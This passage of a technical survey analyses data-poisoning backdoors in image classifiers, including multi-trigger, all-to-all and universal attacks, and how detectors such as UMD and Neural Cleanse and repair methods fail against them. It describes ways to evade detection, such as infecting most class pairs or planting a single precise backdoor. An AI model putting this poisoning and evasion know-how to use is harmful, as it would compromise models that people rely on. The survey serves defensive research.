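UMD doesn't need any label to be clean, but it does need clean class pairs to estimate normal trigger sizes. A single trigger covers at most K of the K(K−1) pairs, or 1/(K−1) of them, so a model with one trigger and many classes always has many clean pairs.

| Classes | Class pairs | Most pairs one trigger can cover | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
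| 3 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 11% |
| 43 | 1,806 | 43 | 2.4% |

The clean-majority assumption thus returns, now applied to class pairs. With ten classes, at least 80 of the 90 pairs are clean whatever mapping the attacker chooses, so the defender doesn't need to assume the attacker is cautious. With two classes, the trigger can infect both pairs, leaving no clean pair for comparison. With three classes, setting aside the infected pairs would leave only three from which to estimate a spread.

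Separate triggers remove this protection. If n triggers each send all other classes to their own label, they infect n(K−1) pairs, a share of n/K. The share of infected labels is the same, so counting pairs instead of labels doesn't by itself help the defender. UMD gains a little by setting one trigger's pairs aside. In a ten-class model with five such triggers, 36 of the 81 remaining pairs, or 44%, are infected. With six triggers, the figure is 56%, so most of the pairs that are supposed to represent clean behaviour have small triggers. As with *Neural Cleanse*, detection could fail with fewer triggers if the infected values distort the estimated spread.

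With ten triggers, one for each label, all 90 pairs are infected. Nine are enough if each is an all-to-all trigger that rotates the labels by a different amount, from one to nine places. Every search then finds a small trigger. UMD can still find a group of pairs that transfer to one another, but that group's trigger sizes look normal compared with the rest. A defender would need a standard from outside the model, such as K-Arm's size threshold, or a test like expected transferability that doesn't estimate what is normal.

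Some models can hold that many backdoors. The *Neural Cleanse* traffic-sign classifier had a trigger for each of its 43 labels, and all 1,806 pairs of source and target labels were infected.

### Tests with several triggers

Xiang and colleagues tested a modest version of this attack on ten CIFAR-10 models. Each model had three patch triggers, and each trigger had a randomly chosen target label to which it sent all the other classes. If the three labels were different, the triggers would cover 27 of the 90 pairs, leaving 70% of the pairs clean.

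For this test, an extended version of UMD selected five clusters per model, one after another, estimated normal trigger sizes from the pairs outside all of them, and then tested each cluster separately. It detected all ten models and identified 28 of the 30 triggers. Of the 50 clusters it selected, it wrongly linked two to a backdoor.

This shows that UMD can separate several triggers when plenty of clean pairs remain. It doesn't cover cases where most pairs are infected, in which selecting more clusters would eventually use up the pairs needed for comparison. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024) tests UMD under harder conditions, with ten triggers in one training set, and reports that UMD did well when all ten shared a target label but poorly when they did not.

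### Other triggers and single-pair attacks

UMD can compare only triggers that its search recovers at least approximately. Xiang and colleagues therefore tested it on CIFAR-10 against attacks whose triggers are harder to recover, training ten models for each. For WaNet, which warps the image slightly, and Blended, which lays a faint pattern over it, the researchers searched for a shared change inside the network instead of in the pixels. UMD detected 80% to 100% of the WaNet models, depending on the number of source classes, and 90% of the Blended models in every setting.

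UMD also detected all ten models with an all-to-one attack that used a different invisible pattern for each image, but only six of ten when the attacker had poisoned only correctly labelled images. Xiang and colleagues call these two attacks "adaptive", along with the three-trigger attack and a one-to-one attack. But these two come from earlier papers, so their triggers were not tailored to UMD.

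The one-to-one attack challenges UMD more directly because it covers one class pair, while UMD always selects at least two. UMD still detected eight of the ten models. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to collateral damage, the trigger's unintended effect on other class pairs. These pairs share the attacker's trigger, so UMD can put them in the same cluster as the intended pair.

Yang and colleagues reduced this damage in one-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10 as they had on GTSRB, by adding images that carried the trigger but kept their correct labels. For a patch trigger, the mislabelled images and the correctly labelled ones each made up 0.1% of the training set. *Neural Cleanse* detected the ordinary attack in 94% of trials and the one with the added images in 48%. With a single-pixel trigger, the added images lowered the detection rate from 78% to 10%.

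PT-RED, which searches each pair separately, dropped much less against the single-pixel attack, from 100% to 84%. Yang and colleagues did not test UMD, which can use the same search. But if the attack leaves only one infected pair, the second pair in UMD's cluster must be clean, and its larger trigger would make the combined size look more normal. An attacker could therefore try to evade UMD with a single precise backdoor or with enough separate triggers to infect the remaining clean pairs.

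### The cost of searching every pair

UMD is also limited in how many classes it can handle, because it runs a search for each ordered pair of classes. That means 90 searches for ten classes, 1,806 for 43 and 999,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Measuring transferability adds less work, because the comparisons can share predictions. One batch of predictions for a source class shows how often a trigger sends that class to each label.

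Shen and colleagues found that *Neural Cleanse* could not finish a pair-by-pair scan of a model with 23 classes, or 506 pairs, in 15 hours. On an ImageNet model, it took more than 55 hours to search once for each label. At that rate, covering every pair would take more than six years, although searches restricted to one source class can use fewer images. K-Arm saves time by concentrating on the most promising pairs, but UMD can't do this because it uses the other pairs to estimate what is normal.

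## Attacks that reach every class of a large classifier

The attack in *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) reached almost all 1,000 ImageNet labels by poisoning less than 0.4% of the training set. Schneider and colleagues note that a typical attack poisons hundreds of images for its one target label. Doing the same for every label would mean poisoning more than 10% of the training set. Their result weakens the case for assuming that extra backdoors require too much poisoning for a stealthy attacker.

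### Earlier attacks with several targets

The One-to-N attack, which Xue and others published in 2020, changes the pixels in a small corner square by different amounts, and each amount selects a different target label. In the companion N-to-One attack, several triggers must appear together to activate a backdoor for one label. Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, state that One-to-N is limited to four target labels. Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, tested One-to-N with four targets and measured attack success rates from 76.3% on GTSRB to 99.6% on MNIST. They used their own implementation because the original code was unavailable. *One-to-N Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Spherical Trigger* (2025) extends the idea to three-dimensional data, where different configurations of a sphere select different labels.

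*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Ni and colleagues, 2022) hid triggers in the red, green and blue channels of colour images, which allows at most three triggers. In the N-to-N version, each channel has its own target label. In the N-to-One version, all three triggers must be present to produce a single target label. *Neural Cleanse* did not flag either model on CIFAR-10. The highest anomaly index was 1.65 for N-to-N, 0.81 for N-to-One and 1.32 for a clean model, all below the threshold of 2.

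The number of infected labels can't explain both misses, since the N-to-One model had only one infected label and scored lowest. A search for small patches probably can't recover a faint pattern in a whole colour channel. On ten classes from TinyImageNet, *Neural Cleanse* did flag the N-to-N model, but it identified only two of the three infected labels and wrongly flagged a clean one. The patterns it recovered looked nothing like the real triggers.

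Xue and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training set for three target labels and 3% for one. They explain that each label needs its own poisoned images, so the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of labels. (They also kept the N-to-One rate low so that a single trigger would not work alone.)

The M-to-N attack of Hou and colleagues infects up to five labels and gives each one up to ten triggers, any one of which makes the model predict that label. The triggers are greyscale pictures of the target class, which a neural network blends invisibly into other images. With all 50 triggers, success rates were above 95% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and accuracy on clean images stayed within about one percentage point of a clean model's.

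Marksman was the first of these attacks to reach every label. The attacker controls training and trains a second network alongside the classifier. Given an image and a chosen label, this network produces a faint change to the image that makes the classifier assign that label. Doan and colleagues compared Marksman with using a separate patch for each label.

| Dataset | Labels | Separate patches, 10% poisoned | Separate patches, 50% poisoned | Clean accuracy lost at 50% | Marksman, 10% poisoned |
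|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 29.8% | 99.6% | 2.2 points | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 48.7% | 99.0% | 5.8 points | 100% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 37.6% | 99.3% | 5.1 points | 99.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0.3% | 95.1% | 5.2 points | 99.9% |

These figures suggest that separate triggers need a great deal of poisoned data. With 200 labels and a poisoning rate of 10%, separate triggers did no better than guessing. Marksman lost at most one point of clean accuracy at that rate. Its trigger generator also worked for an attacker who could only poison data. New models trained on the poisoned images misclassified more than 99% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

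### Triggers built from shared features

Schneider and colleagues consider an attacker who can alter some images and labels in a dataset collected from the web but cannot control training. Their attack exploits similarities among many of the classes.

The attacker starts with a publicly available image model that turns each picture into a list of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar numbers. The attacker then compresses these lists to the 30 features that best separate the classes and gives each class a code of 30 binary digits, one per feature. A digit is 1 if the class is above average on that feature and 0 if it is below. The trigger displays the target class's code, either as a black-and-white grid covering 3.8% of the image or as coloured rectangles blended over the whole image.

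Two dog breeds might have codes that agree on 27 of the 30 digits. A poisoned image for one breed would then also teach the model most of the trigger for the other. If the attacker spreads 2,000 poisoned images over 1,000 labels, each label gets two, but every image contains all 30 digits. If a digit is 1 for half of the classes, the model trains on about 1,000 examples of each value. With an unrelated pattern for every label, it would train on each pattern only twice.

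The number of features the model has to learn can also grow much more slowly than the number of labels. Ten binary digits are enough to give 1,000 classes different codes, and 13 are enough for 6,000. Codes based on real similarities need more digits. Schneider and colleagues found that even 30 were too few to distinguish all the ImageNet classes.

### What 1,000 labels cost

The main experiment compared these triggers with random patterns, one for each label, on a 1,000-class version of ImageNet. The figures are attack success rates averaged over all labels.

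| Poisoned images | Share of training set | Images per label | Shared features, patch | Random patterns, patch | Shared features, blended | Random patterns, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 2 | 80.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.39% | 5 | 95.5% | 2.1% | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| 8,000 | 0.62% | 8 | 95.7% | 100% | 92.9% | 0.1% |

Clean accuracy gave no warning. With patch triggers it was about 68.9%, against 68.5% for a model trained on clean data.

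The attack worked with two images per label when it used shared features, and it worked perfectly with eight when it used random patches. An attacker can therefore infect all 1,000 labels without shared features by poisoning 0.62% of the data, far below the 10% that the usual estimate suggests. The model learned the shared features gradually throughout training, but it learned the random patches only after about 70 passes through the data, when it began to overfit. If a developer stopped training earlier, the model would probably never learn the random-patch backdoor.

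The success of the random patches also casts doubt on the table from *Marksman Backdoor*. Separate patches had no effect on TinyImageNet, even though a poisoning rate of 10% gives roughly 50 images per label. The number of labels alone can't explain this failure, so the design of the patches or the training procedure must matter a great deal.

In their earlier study of ImageNet, Lukas and Kerschbaum needed 4,000 poisoned images to reach a 93% success rate with a small patch and one target label. With shared features, 5,000 poisoned images were enough to average 95.5% over 1,000 target labels. The patches differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that targeting 1,000 labels takes 1,000 times as many poisoned images as targeting one.

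Calling the attack "universal" is a slight exaggeration, because it did not work for every label. With 2,000 poisoned images, the median success rate was 98% and the mean was 81%, but the lowest rate for any label was zero. It was still zero with 5,000 images.

Schneider and colleagues then kept the number of poisoned images at 12,000 and increased the number of labels.

| Labels | Images per label | Share of training set | Shared features | Random patterns |
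|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6 | 0.40% | 99.73% | 99.98% |
| 4,000 | 3 | 0.22% | 91.75% | 0.03% |
| 6,000 | 2 | 0.15% | 47.31% | 0.02% |

The shared-feature attack lost half its success as the number of labels rose from 2,000 to 6,000. The amount of clean data also grew, from 3.0 to 7.8 million images, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss is due to the added labels. Schneider and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attackers could alter more than 0.15% of some web-scale datasets, for example by taking over web domains. They poisoned about that share of the data in the test with 6,000 labels.

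### Labels with one poisoned image each

Poisoning some labels can make an attack on others succeed. Schneider and colleagues call this inter-class poison transferability and tested it by dividing the 1,000 ImageNet labels into two groups. They poisoned one image for each of the 100 labels in the first group and spread the other poisoned images evenly over the remaining 900 labels. They then trained a series of models, increasing the number of poisoned images in the second group each time.

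At first, the triggers for the 100 labels almost never worked. As the other 900 labels were poisoned more heavily, the average success rate for the 100 rose to over 70%, although each still had only one poisoned image. When the triggers were random patterns, poisoning the other labels more heavily made no difference.

The second group doesn't have to be large. In further runs with 4,600 poisoned images, the success rate for the 100 labels was 72.8% when the other images were spread over a second group of 900 labels, about five each, and 67.7% when the second group had only 100 labels, about 45 each.

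Suppose a company audits every training image in the first group because it cares most about those labels. It would have to find one poisoned image among roughly 1,300 for each label, while most of the poisoned data would be under labels it considered unimportant. The experiment doesn't show whether removing that one image would protect the label, because every label in the group always had one.

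### Repairing and detecting the universal backdoor

Schneider and colleagues tried four repair methods: fine-tuning, fine-pruning (which first removes parts of the network that stay inactive on clean images), *Neural Cleanse*, and neural attention distillation (which trains the model to match the internal activations of a fine-tuned copy). Each method used 1% of the clean training set, or about 12,800 images, and was stopped if it lowered clean accuracy by more than 2%.

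None of them removed the backdoor. The attack success rate fell by 6 to 10 points when the attacker had poisoned 2,000 images, and by at most one point with 5,000. The 1,000 random patches were about as durable, losing no more than two points, so sharing features probably doesn't explain why the attack is hard to remove. Completely removing the weakest version took about 40% of the clean training set, or 512,466 images.

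*Neural Cleanse* uses an outlier test to choose which recovered trigger to remove, but a model with nearly all of its 1,000 labels infected has almost no clean labels to compare against. UMD would also have no clean baseline, because a fully successful attack infects all 999,000 class pairs.

Expected transferability looks more promising in principle, because it needs no clean labels for comparison, but Schneider and colleagues did not test it.

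They did test STRIP, which inspects inputs while the model is in use. It mixes each input with other images and flags the input if the predictions hardly vary. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it missed 39% of the images with patches and 68% of those with blended triggers.

### Making the triggers invisible

*IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the easily visible grids and coloured rectangles with faint noise. It links classes that have similar codes and trains a network to produce a noise pattern for each class. Information passes along the links, so similar classes get related patterns. Training penalises patterns that are too visible and rewards those that make a publicly available model assign the target label.

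Lin and colleagues compared their attack with the blended version of the universal backdoor on ImageNet.

| Poisoning rate | Images per label | Universal backdoor, blended | IU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 2 | 0.4% | 72.0% |
| 0.39% | 5 | 74.9% | 85.8% |
| 0.62% | 8 | 92.9% | 93.8% |
| 0.86% | 11 | 94.3% | 94.4% |

Their abstract gives a success rate of "up to 91.3%" at poisoning rates as low as 0.16%, but the detailed results show 72.0% at that rate and 91.3% at 0.62%. At the lowest rate, the visible patch did better than the invisible trigger, with 80.1%. Clean accuracy hardly changed, averaging 69.66% to 69.72% in the backdoored models and 69.71% in the clean one.

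A pattern can fool a model that has no backdoor, so part of the measured success could come from the patterns themselves. On a vision transformer, a different type of network from the one used to design the patterns, the success rate was 5.1% at a poisoning rate of 0.16% and 75.4% at 0.62%, so the poisoned data clearly mattered too.

Lin and colleagues also removed the links between classes, the most direct test of whether sharing helps. At a poisoning rate of 0.62% and with noise at their usual visibility, the success rate fell from 91.3% to 15.1%. With more visible noise, it fell only from 93.1% to 83.9%, and with the faintest noise, it fell from 82.0% to 1.1%. The model can learn a conspicuous pattern for each label separately, but it seems to need support from related labels to learn a very faint one. Too many links also hurt, lowering the success rate at the usual visibility to 77.6%.

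The attack did worse with fewer labels. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, it reached 72.0% with two poisoned images per label. On CIFAR-10, which has ten, it needed 31 per label, a poisoning rate of 0.62%, to reach the same figure. Lin and colleagues argue that ten classes are too few for the triggers to reinforce one another strongly, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

They tested eight defences:

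- Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation, each with 1% of the clean data, lowered the attack success rate by 3.6 to 7.8 points.
- STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC inspect individual inputs. Lin and colleagues scored them by the probability that a triggered image looks more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance. STRIP and SCALE-UP scored between 0.31 and 0.46. IBD-PSC scored 0.75 and 0.65 at the two higher poisoning rates, but 0.27 at 0.16%.
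- BARBIE and MM-BD inspect the model. Both classified all three backdoored models as clean.

At the lowest rate, IBD-PSC scored 0.27, which is well below chance, so triggered images looked systematically less suspicious than clean ones. Lin and colleagues call the attack undetectable by IBD-PSC at this rate, but a defender who knew about the pattern could reverse the test and score 0.73. MM-BD's failure is easier to explain, because it needs clean labels for comparison and the attacker had targeted every label.

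### When extra targets make an attack harder

The all-to-X attacks of Wang, Tian and colleagues were less reliable with more target labels, because the model has to infer the target from the image's true class. A universal trigger contains a description of the target, so the true class doesn't matter.

Shared features help with all-to-X attacks as well. Wang, Tian and colleagues grouped similar source classes, which makes each group easier to recognise, and gave each group a target class that looks very different. This raised success rates by an average of 6.7% on CIFAR-10, 16.4% on CIFAR-100 and 14.1% on TinyImageNet.

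Extra targets are a more serious obstacle for the attack in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026). Its trigger is the type of graphics processor that runs the model, so the attacker adds nothing to the input. Processors add numbers in different orders and round the results differently, so the same model can produce slightly different scores on two devices. The attacker edits the model so that a chosen image lies almost exactly on the boundary between two classes, then adjusts the rounding differences until the two devices assign the image to different classes.

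With one target image, the attack succeeded in at least 94% of trials for almost every combination of model and devices. Möller and colleagues then tried sets of two to five randomly chosen images, with 100 runs for each configuration. The success rate fell with each added image. It could still exceed 50% with up to four images, but the attack was ineffective with five.

These targets are individual images, so the limit of four can't be compared directly with a number of infected labels. The limit arises because each image needs its own small change to the model's decision boundary. A change made for one image doesn't help with an unrelated one and may even undo the change made for it, and all the changes together must leave the model's other predictions intact. In a universal backdoor, by contrast, poisoned images for different labels teach the model many of the same features.

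Separate changes don't always reach a limit so early, as the 1,000 random patches show. Those patches were large, clear patterns that the model could learn to respond to strongly, whereas the hardware attack has to place every image so close to a boundary that rounding errors decide the result. Möller and colleagues also limited each attack to six rounds of optimisation, so a longer search might work for more than four images.

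This precision makes the backdoor easy to remove. After one step of fine-tuning on clean data, at most 6% of the hardware-triggered backdoors still worked.

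## Ten triggers in one training set

The triggers in a universal backdoor resemble one another because a single attacker designs them together, but attackers who poison the same dataset independently may use triggers that have nothing in common. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* simulates this by putting ten published kinds of trigger into one training set. It tests whether the triggers interfere with one another and whether existing defences can find or remove them.

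### The triggers and their labels

Four of the triggers are small marks: a single changed pixel (OnePixel), a checkerboard (BadNets), a perturbed version of that checkerboard (Adv) and an optimised patch (Trojan). Blend, SIG, Smooth and Nash alter the whole image, for example with a faint overlay, a wave pattern or a photo filter. Dynamic generates a different pattern for each image, and WaNet warps the image slightly.

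In the main test, called parallel poisoning, the researchers chose training images at random, split them into ten equal groups and added a different trigger to each group. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each trigger got 500 of them at a total poisoning rate of 10%. The researchers then relabelled the poisoned images in one of three ways:

- **One shared label.** All ten triggers lead to the same label, so the model has ten triggers but only one infected label.
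- **All-to-all.** Every trigger sends class y to label y+1, which infects all ten labels. Because the triggers all use the same rotation, they still cover only ten of the 90 class pairs.
- **Random labels.** The new label is a random choice from all the classes.

The paper's formula for random labels doesn't specify whether each trigger or each image gets its own label, but the results imply that each trigger kept one fixed label. If every image had its own random label, the trigger would carry no information about it, and a model could match the assigned label only about 10% of the time. Eight of the ten triggers had success rates above 88%.

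The two exceptions were BadNets, with an average success rate of 52%, and Adv, with 42%. The paper suggests that other triggers can easily influence fixed patterns like these. A more specific explanation is that the two triggers are similar checkerboards but had different labels. In each of the four networks tested, their success rates add up to between 91% and 96%, as would be expected if the network nearly always detected a checkerboard but could not distinguish the two. When they shared a label, both worked almost every time.

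The published percentages support this reading. On every network, the BadNets figures correspond to whole numbers of images out of 93, and the Adv figures to whole numbers out of 88. The researchers probably started with 100 test images and, for each trigger, left out those already in its target class, which would mean the two triggers had different targets.

If ten triggers each target one of ten labels chosen at random, they infect 6.5 labels on average, so the random setting usually leaves a few labels clean, but not a majority.

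### Ten triggers can coexist

The ten triggers worked as well together as separately when they shared one label. On ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, their average attack success rate was 97.95%, compared with 97.96% for ten models with one trigger each. Clean accuracy was 92.88%, compared with an average of 93.11% for the single-trigger models. Each trigger in the joint attack had only a tenth as much poisoned data as in the single-trigger models, which used the full 10% for one trigger.

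These figures show that many triggers can coexist, but they cover only one infected label. With all-to-all labels, the average attack success rate on the same network was 78%, and clean accuracy fell to 90.66%, about 2.5 points below the single-trigger average.

Two vision transformers showed no such loss, averaging 94% with all-to-all labels and keeping clean accuracy above 98%. The researchers fine-tuned the transformers from pre-trained weights but trained the convolutional networks from scratch. An all-to-all backdoor works only if the model recognises the true class, so the attack can succeed more often on a more accurate model.

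The researchers then lowered the poisoning rate. The table gives average success rates on CIFAR-10 over all ten triggers and four networks (ResNet-18, MobileNet-V2 and two sizes of vision transformer).

| Total poisoning rate | Images per trigger | One shared label | All-to-all | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 98% | 88% | 86% |
| 1% | 50 | 83% | 38% | 66% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 64% | 15% | 41% |
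| 0.2% | 10 | 33% | 3% | 23% |

At a 0.2% poisoning rate, an all-to-all trigger has about one poisoned image per source class, so the model has very little data for learning ten different redirections. The paper suggests that the rotating labels also interfere with one another, both within a trigger and between triggers. With a shared or fixed random label, the model can learn the same association from all ten of a trigger's images.

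Success rates for individual triggers varied widely around the averages. When the triggers shared a target label and each had ten poisoned images, Dynamic still worked on 90% of images and Blend on 52%, while Smooth and Nash worked on about 2%. If ten attackers each poisoned ten images, the model would probably contain a few working backdoors and several failed ones.

The researchers attribute the failures at low rates to weak triggers, not to competition between them, but this is hard to confirm because they compared single and joint attacks only at the 10% rate. The BadNets checkerboard, which shared the dataset with nine other triggers, reached 43% with ten images and 96% with 25, while Lukas and Kerschbaum's single patch reached 69% with only five. The patches and training procedures differed, but the gap is consistent with some competition when poisoned data is scarce.

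Clean accuracy averaged between 95.1% and 96.2% across all these settings. Except in the all-to-all attack on ResNet-18, a defender could learn little from clean accuracy about how many triggers a model contained.

The attack's success rate varied more on larger images. The researchers used the first 20 classes of ImageNet, with 26,000 training images, and reported results for five triggers. At a 10% poisoning rate with one shared label, four of the triggers averaged between 85% and 96% over two networks, but Trojan averaged only 31%. With all-to-all labels, the average over the five triggers was 79% on a vision transformer and 42% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. At a 1% poisoning rate, triggers that covered the whole image did much better than small patches. With a shared label, Blend, which covers the whole image, averaged 65%, while BadNets, a small patch, averaged 8%.

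### Later triggers can overwrite earlier ones

Attackers may also act one after another, for example when one fine-tunes a model that another has already poisoned. To imitate this, the researchers added a new trigger to the training of a ResNet-18 every ten epochs (passes through the data). The OnePixel trigger worked on 91.85% of images at first, on 40.95% after they added BadNets, and on 2.48% after Trojan. Almost all the triggers weakened in the same way once others followed.

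An overwritten backdoor isn't necessarily gone, so overwriting may not limit how many backdoors a model can accumulate. Li and Dai (2024), in *BackdoorIndicator*, showed that batch normalisation can hide a backdoor. Batch-normalisation layers rescale the signals inside a network using running averages from recent training. When the training data changes, the averages shift, and an old trigger may stop working even though the weights that respond to it are still there.

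Li and Dai planted two backdoors with the same target label in a CIFAR-10 classifier, one after the other. The first made the model misclassify cars in front of vertically striped walls, and the second used a pattern of pixels. The first backdoor seemed to fade almost as quickly with the second one present as without it. But when they restored the running averages from before the second attack, they found that the first backdoor had largely survived. Without a second backdoor, it faded quickly even with the old averages restored.

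They explain this by noting that triggered images look nothing like ordinary images of the target class. Training on clean data therefore gradually erases the link between triggered images and the target label. A second backdoor with the same target maintains the link, even if its trigger looks different. Li and Dai caution that this may not hold for every combination of backdoors.

When the targets differ, the later backdoor damages the earlier one. In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) planted a WaNet trigger for label 1 and then a pixel pattern for label 0, while also restoring the old averages. The first trigger's success rate fell steadily, and much faster than under ordinary fine-tuning. They call this a collision, because training in the second backdoor makes the model assign a different label to unfamiliar images.

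Backdoors with different targets can coexist when the model learns them together. In the parallel test with random labels, most of the ten triggers worked nearly every time. Collision therefore depends mainly on when the model learns each backdoor, and doesn't limit an attacker who controls the whole training set.

The sequential results in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* are harder to interpret. ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, and the paper does not report whether the averages were restored or whether the triggers shared a label in this test. Under the paper's formal definition, the earlier poisoned images also stay in the training set, which should have helped the earlier triggers survive. Some triggers that stopped working may still have been present in the weights.

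The success rate of one trigger, BadNets, had fallen to 45% by the time the researchers added Dynamic, but it then returned to 100%. The researchers call this cross-activation and attribute it to similar pixel patterns. Trojan and Dynamic, both produced by optimisation, were the most alike. Trojan activated the Dynamic backdoor 94% of the time, and Dynamic activated the Trojan backdoor 79% of the time.

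Cross-activation makes it harder to say how many backdoors a model has. Ten patterns in the training data may produce fewer than ten separate rules in the model, since one rule can respond to several patterns. A model that passes a test for one trigger can also become vulnerable to that trigger again if a later attacker adds a similar one.

### Several triggers on one image

The third kind of attack, called hybrid poisoning, stacks several triggers on the same image and gives it one target label. The researchers used BadNets, Dynamic, Nash and WaNet. At each step, the new trigger contributes 25% of the result and the previous image 75%. If the steps were simple blends, four of them would leave the original image with a weight of 0.75⁴, or 32%, the first trigger with 11% and the last with 25%. This may be why triggers applied earlier tended to lose some of their effect.

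The stacked trigger worked on at least 90% of images. Some of its components also worked alone, although the training set contained them only in combination. Nash reached 97% early in training and settled at 53%, and WaNet fell from 46% to 21%. Blend and SIG, which were not part of the stack, also activated the backdoor for a while, but they no longer did by the end of training.

A hybrid attack infects only one label, so it doesn't threaten detectors that need most labels to be clean. But a defender could still recover one component and mistake it for the whole trigger.

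### Detecting ten triggers

The researchers ran the detectors *Neural Cleanse*, UMD, MM-BD and RNP-U on models with ten parallel triggers. RNP-U makes a model unlearn the features of clean images before looking for a backdoor. They scored the detectors by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All four did well when the triggers shared one label. Their scores fell by nearly 50% with all-to-all labels and by about 40% with random ones, leaving them little better than chance. RNP-U did best throughout, but even it could not identify the infected labels in these two settings.

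The number of triggers was the same in all three settings, so it can't be why the detectors failed. *Neural Cleanse* failed because clean labels were no longer the majority. When the researchers measured the smallest change needed to reach each label, the sizes varied but didn't distinguish infected labels from clean ones. MM-BD would probably fail for the same reason.

UMD relies on clean class pairs rather than clean labels, so the clean-majority assumption doesn't fully explain its failure. With random labels, the triggers infect about 65% of the pairs on average, which leaves UMD without a sound baseline. With all-to-all labels, however, 80 of the 90 pairs are clean, the same number as in an attack with a single all-to-all trigger, and UMD had caught 95% of those single-trigger attacks on CIFAR-10.

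One possible reason is that the backdoors worked less reliably here, on 78% of triggered images in ResNet-18 compared with about 90% in the models used to test UMD. Another is that searches for different class pairs may return mixtures of several triggers that don't transfer well from one pair to another. The experiments test neither explanation, but they suggest that UMD can fail even when there are enough clean pairs.

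### Removing ten triggers

The researchers also tried five removal methods, giving each 500 clean images, or 1% of the training set. Three of these, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation (NAD), had also failed against the universal backdoor. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) removes the neurons most sensitive to small disturbances, and the Anti-Backdoor Model (ABM), a newer method, uses interactions between triggers. The table shows the average success rate of the ten triggers after each method and the range of clean accuracy across the three settings.

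| Method | One shared label | All-to-all | Random labels | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 82.5% | 88.3% | 93–94% |
| Fine-tuning | 79.9% | 70.3% | 86.3% | 91–92% |
| Fine-pruning | 65.1% | 64.3% | 80.1% | 83–88% |
| NAD | 30.8% | 53.5% | 62.9% | 85–87% |
| ANP | 9.7% | 67.5% | 79.1% | 85–87% |
| ABM | 23.7% | 49.3% | 68.1% | 89–90% |

(The paper's text gives 58.7% for ABM in the all-to-all setting, which disagrees with its own table.)

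ANP did best against a single infected label, leaving an average attack success rate of 9.7%, compared with 67.5% for all-to-all labels. Even in the single-label case, clean accuracy fell by nearly nine points, whereas it fell by at most two when Lukas and Kerschbaum removed a single patch trigger.

After each of the five methods, attack success rates were higher with random labels than with all-to-all labels, although random labels usually infect fewer classes. The number of infected labels therefore doesn't determine how hard a model is to repair. An all-to-all backdoor may be more fragile because it also depends on the true class.

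The averages also don't show how unevenly the repairs worked across triggers. With random labels, ANP cut WaNet's success rate to 3% but left Dynamic's at 100%, and Adv's rose from 39% to 84%. A defender who tested the repaired model with WaNet alone would conclude that the repair had succeeded.

The researchers propose combining methods. They first used unlearning to expose the backdoor, then applied fine-tuning, ANP or another removal method. They report attack success rates of 3% or less and clean accuracy above 90%, but they call these tests preliminary and don't give the labelling they used or the result for each trigger. The figures would be very good for all-to-all or random labels but less surprising for a shared label, where ANP alone came within seven points.

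*Neural Cleanse* got a similar result on 43 infected labels by patching every one, but it used ten times the share of training data, and inversion could recover the small triggers.

### Planting a known backdoor to expose an unknown one

Because backdoors affect one another, a defender can plant one and watch what happens to it. Li and Dai do this in federated learning, where a central server sends a model to many clients, each client trains it on private data, and the server averages the results. The server can inspect the returned models but not the data, so a malicious client can return a model with a backdoor.

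Their method, BackdoorIndicator, has four steps in each round:

1. The server takes images unrelated to the task and gives each one a random label from the task. For a CIFAR-10 model, it used 800 images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with different classes.
2. It trains the model on these images, with a penalty for changing the weights too much, and sends the model to the clients.
3. When the clients return their models, the server restores the batch-normalisation averages and measures, for each label, how many of its planted images the model still classifies as planted.
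4. It rejects a client's model if the highest of these figures is above a threshold, 95% for CIFAR-10, and names that label as the attacker's target.

An honest client's training erases the planted associations, but a backdoor preserves the ones that share its target label. Planting images for only one label would miss backdoors aimed at any other, so the server uses random labels to cover every possible target. The overhead grows slowly with the number of labels. On CIFAR-100, about eight planted images per label were enough to catch 85% of malicious updates, but this also wrongly flagged 16% of honest ones.

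Late in the training of a CIFAR-10 model, the method caught 99.2% of updates containing a simple pixel trigger and wrongly flagged 15.0% of honest ones. It was weaker against more advanced attacks early in training, catching 16.8% of the updates in the worst case. An attacker who knows about the defence can train on clean data first to erase the planted images. This reduced detection to 53%, and limiting the size of each client's update raised it to 75%.

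BackdoorIndicator tests each label separately against a fixed threshold, so it doesn't need most labels to be clean. But Li and Dai considered attacks with one target class. An all-to-all backdoor would send unfamiliar images to many labels, and it might not preserve the planted images for any one label well enough to pass the threshold.

The false alarms arise because neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to an arbitrary class with high confidence, so an honest client's model may classify the images planted for one label correctly by chance. Li and colleagues avoid this in Coward by using collision. Their server plants its own trigger as a watermark, with a separate target label. An honest client's training leaves the watermark mostly intact, but a backdoor with a different target damages it, so the server rejects models that have lost it. A model that is overconfident about unfamiliar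 images therefore looks honest.

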